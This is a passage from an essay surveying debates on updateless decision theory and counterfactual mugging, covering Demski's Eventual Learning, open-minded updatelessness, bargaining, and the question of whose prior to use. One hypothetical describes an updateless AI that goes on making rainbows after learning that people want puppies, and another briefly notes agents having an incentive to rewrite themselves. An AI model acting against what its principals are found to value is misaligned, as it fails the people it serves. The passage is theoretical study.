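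If you keep paying, by the hundredth week you will have given up $10,000 for the sake of a world that never existed, and Demski suspects you may feel like a fool. He then replaces the coin with a binary digit of pi and asks whether the other value still feels as real as the weeks go by.

Some readers didn't share his unease. One thought this was no different from a predictor that turns up once and asks for a recurring payment. Another would pay every week for a coin toss, but leaned towards never paying for a digit of pi because a different digit would conflict with other things they had observed. Demski later conceded that the example mainly persuades people who already have the intuition.

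One commenter suggested that when you should stop paying might depend on when you would have found the digit on your own. If you would have calculated it by day 1,000, you would turn down the same offer when first hearing it on day 1,001, so perhaps you should stop paying then. Demski wasn't sure that the date helps, because in the imagined case where the digit is odd, you would eventually calculate it and find that it is odd.

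He did think that the digit's position matters. A mugging seemed compelling to him if the digit was very far into pi, and less so the closer it was to the beginning. This fits his view that a toss is fair if he can naturally see it as part of a series that comes out about half heads and has no other pattern he could exploit with his limited intelligence. Very late digits of pi form a series like this for anyone who can't calculate them, but many people know the first few by heart.

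This gives a reason to treat the millionth digit as open and the parity of 0 as settled. But the boundary depends on who is reasoning. A machine that has stored the first trillion digits can predict the millionth, so that digit is as settled for the machine as the parity of 0 is for you.

### Why an agent might need to revise its prior

Demski's main argument is that an agent has to learn which problem it is facing, and a strictly updateless agent may be unable to. He imagines an agent that thinks at first that it is equally likely to end up on Earth or in Lizard World. The lizards reward agents whose policy is to update everywhere else, including on Earth. Before the agent knows where it will be, a policy of paying in a mugging on Earth is worth half of $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth half of whatever the lizards offer. If they offer more than $4,950, the agent refuses to pay on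 Earth, even though it can see that it is not in Lizard World.

Even if the agent gives the lizards only a one-in-a-million chance, a reward of about $5 billion is enough to sway it. An agent that updates would stop caring about them once it saw that it was on Earth. One commenter objected that there could be just as many worlds that reward the opposite behaviour. Demski admitted that he had overstated the problem, but he doubted that everything would cancel out.

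One of his suggestions, Eventual Learning, is that an agent should be updateless relative to beliefs that lag behind what it currently knows. At time t it judges policies using everything it had learned by some time f(t), which must keep growing without limit. If the lag is one year and a coin lands tails, the agent makes 52 weekly payments and then stops. Before the toss, this policy has an expected value of (52 × $10,000 − 52 × $100)/2 = $257,400. An agent that updates at once gets nothing, while one that never updates expects to gain $4,950 every week for as long as the game lasts.

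If you apply the same rule to mathematics, a digit of pi that you calculated this morning is still open, but the parity of 0 is not, because you learned it in childhood. This matches most people's reactions quite well. The rule also implies that if you calculated the 10,000th digit as a student and still remember it, you should refuse to pay, while a friend who calculates it today should pay. Demski uses Eventual Learning mainly to show that updateless agents can fail to learn in a way that seems bad, and he doesn't necessarily endorse it as a requirement of rationality.

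An imaginary critic in the essay points out that an agent that updates at all has an incentive to rewrite itself so that it won't. Demski replies that he knows of no proof that updateless agents are free from such incentives, and that an agent with a very broad prior would probably want to rewrite itself too. His 2025 paper with colleagues sketches proofs for some cases, under strong assumptions. He also thinks that decision problems hide the difficulty by assuming that the agent's prior is correct. For example, saying that the coin is fair tells the agent which prior to use.

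A commenter on the essay agreed that no agent can be perfectly updateless and also learn. They would keep the original prior for physics but learn about logic, so no calculated digit would stay open indefinitely.

### Learning which prior is right

To persuade the critic, Demski supposes that we know exactly what people value and want to build an updateless AI that uses the human prior. In this scenario, we have narrowed the prior down to two candidates, and the AI will be able to work out which is right. Acting on an even mixture of the two would be a catastrophe according to one of them. The critic agrees that the AI should use the answer it works out. Demski thinks we are in a similar position, because we are still working out which prior to endorse.

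One reader didn't see why this required any change to updateless decision theory. Suppose one envelope contains $100, opening the other costs $10,000, and a long calculation shows which is which. An updateless AI will adopt the policy of doing the calculation and opening the envelope with the $100, or leaving both closed if it doesn't have time.

Demski answered with the example of an AI that doesn't know whether people value puppies or rainbows but can find out. Making as many rainbows as possible is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and making as many puppies as possible is worth 90 if they value puppies, which are harder to make. So far, the AI does better by finding out first. If the two values are equally likely, it averages 95 by making whichever one people value, compared with 50 if it always makes rainbows.

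But people with either set of values might also care about what the AI would make if they had the other set. Demski calls such values "nosy neighbors". If they care about both cases equally, always making rainbows is worth 200 when people value rainbows and nothing when they value puppies, for an average of 100. Finding out first still averages 95. An updateless AI will therefore make rainbows even after it learns that people want puppies.

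### Open-minded updatelessness

Demski's title refers to an idea from Macé, Clifton and Kollin's *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023). They ask what an updateless agent should do when it thinks of a possibility it had never considered. A closed-minded agent keeps its plan, while an open-minded agent works out what prior it should have had at the start, given what it can now conceive of, and switches to the policy that looks best from that prior.

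Their example is a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or keep going. Alice faces a predictor that moves first and will swerve if it expects her never to swerve, so she plans never to swerve. The predictor keeps going, and it occurs to her that some predictors might be crazy and never swerve whatever she does. If the chance of a crazy predictor is c, her original plan is worth −10 × c, because a crash is worth −10 to her. Swerving when the predictor keeps going is worth −1. She should change her plan only if she now thinks that c should have been above 10% from the start.

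This differs from ordinary updating, which would tell Alice to swerve as soon as she saw the predictor keep going. An open-minded Alice who settles on c = 5% drives on. But a normal predictor could keep going to make her think of crazy predictors. If this persuades her to swerve, she loses 1, whereas she would have lost nothing by sticking to her plan. Macé and colleagues accept this risk because refusing to reconsider seems worse to them.

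The same approach would help with a predictor that chooses its questions unfairly. Suppose you had never considered that it might ask only about even digits. Once the idea occurs to you, you work out what probability you should have given it, and refuse to pay if that probability is above 98%. You can do this without using the fact that this digit is even. Macé and colleagues leave open whether an agent should also update on its calculations.

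### Bargaining over how often to pay

Demski also suggests treating the possibilities in the prior as parties to a bargain, an idea he credits to Scott Garrabrant and a forum writer called Diffractor. You look for a policy that is fair to each possibility instead of adding up their expected winnings. His example uses Nash bargaining, which here means maximising the product of what you end up with in the two cases. You start with $500, and the predictor will ask you for $100 five times, all based on the same coin toss.

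| Times you pay | Money if heads | Money if tails | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | $5,450 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | $10,400 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | $15,350 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | $20,300 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | $25,250 | 0 |

You should pay all five times if you maximise the average, but twice if you maximise the product. Maximising the product is a middle course between paying forever and never paying, although the number of times you pay depends heavily on how much money you have. If you start with $1,000, paying all five times gives the highest product. In general, under this rule you stop once you have given away about half your money, whether the coin is physical or a digit of pi.

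Demski calls the idea hand-wavy. The agent in the tails case gains nothing from the deal, so it has no reason to bargain unless the mugging is part of a larger agreement that benefits it elsewhere.

### What it costs to leave a fact open

Soto, in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, doubts that any of this removes the underlying conflict. Learning the trillionth digit of pi might help you in many situations you can't foresee. But if you let it affect what you do, you can no longer coordinate with the version of yourself for whom the digit is different. You face the same choice about the hundredth digit, the tenth, and whether Fermat's last theorem is true.

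You could avoid the conflict if you knew exactly when you would need the digit. If it will only be useful when a quiz-show host asks for it, you can decide in advance to calculate it for the quiz and ignore it everywhere else. The early stage in Demski's policy selection works this way when the upcoming problems are known. Soto's difficulty arises because you usually don't know when you will need the digit.

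Suppose an agent can't tell the situations apart and needs one rule for both muggings and ordinary bets on which it could win or lose $10,000. Judged beforehand, ignoring the digit gains the agent $4,950 in each mugging but gives up the $5,000 that calculating would earn in each bet. Ignoring it is therefore better only if the agent expects at least slightly more muggings than bets, and few people expect to meet the predictor that often.

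Soto accepted Yudkowsky's point that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant. But the agent has to decide in advance which actions may depend on which information, and it may decide badly. Another commenter suggested that information still couldn't hurt, since in the worst case you can do what you would have done without it. However, you first have to recognise the worst case, and if you use everything you know to decide what to ignore, you have already let it affect your choice.

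Soto thinks open-minded updatelessness doesn't avoid this trade-off and is only a search for partial commitments that seem good by our current judgment. A defender of the idea replied that if you know of a specific way in which staying open-minded could harm you, and you think it likely enough, then open-minded updatelessness itself recommends that you stop being open-minded. If you don't know of one, the defender argued, it would be arbitrary to assume that staying open-minded will do more harm than good.

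Dai, who first proposed updateless choice, has become less confident about it. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), he says it isn't clear how to make "the most obvious idea of logical updatelessness" work, and he isn't sure the whole approach is on the right track. One of his worries is that commitment races extend into what he calls logical time, in which an agent moves earlier by committing after less thought. An agent that wants to move first therefore has a reason to judge its policies from an ever more ignorant starting point. Leaving more facts open may let it commit first, but also makes it more likely to commit to something foolish.

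### Whose ignorance should you use?

Carlsmith sympathises with following the policy you would have wanted to commit to, but he can't tell which earlier state of knowledge you should use. You could go back to just before you learned the digit, to your childhood, or to some imagined point before your birth. He asks what probability you would assign, at that last point, to being born into a world where 2 + 2 = 5.

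The beliefs you actually held in the past aren't always a good basis for choosing policies. As a child you may have belonged to a religion that you now reject, and you probably wouldn't want to be bound by the policies that seemed best to you then. You could instead imagine a much wiser child, but you would have to decide which facts this child knows.

You may also never have known about the game without knowing the digit. In Nesov's problem, the predictor announces both together. To find the policy you would have chosen, you then have to imagine someone who understands the offer but hasn't heard the digit.

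The participant in the 2025 discussion proposed using everything you learned before the predictor announces the digit. This roughly matches most people's intuitions about the cases. You refuse to pay over whether 0 is even because you already knew that it is, but you pay over the 10,000th digit of pi because you had never looked it up, even if you calculate it a moment later.

But the rule conflicts with the successor argument if the successor calculates the digit before it meets the predictor. The successor then knows that the digit is even, so under the rule it should refuse. The AI that wrote it did not know this and would have wanted it to pay. The same conflict arises for Dai's paperclip machine if it checks the millionth digit of pi before it hears about the swap.
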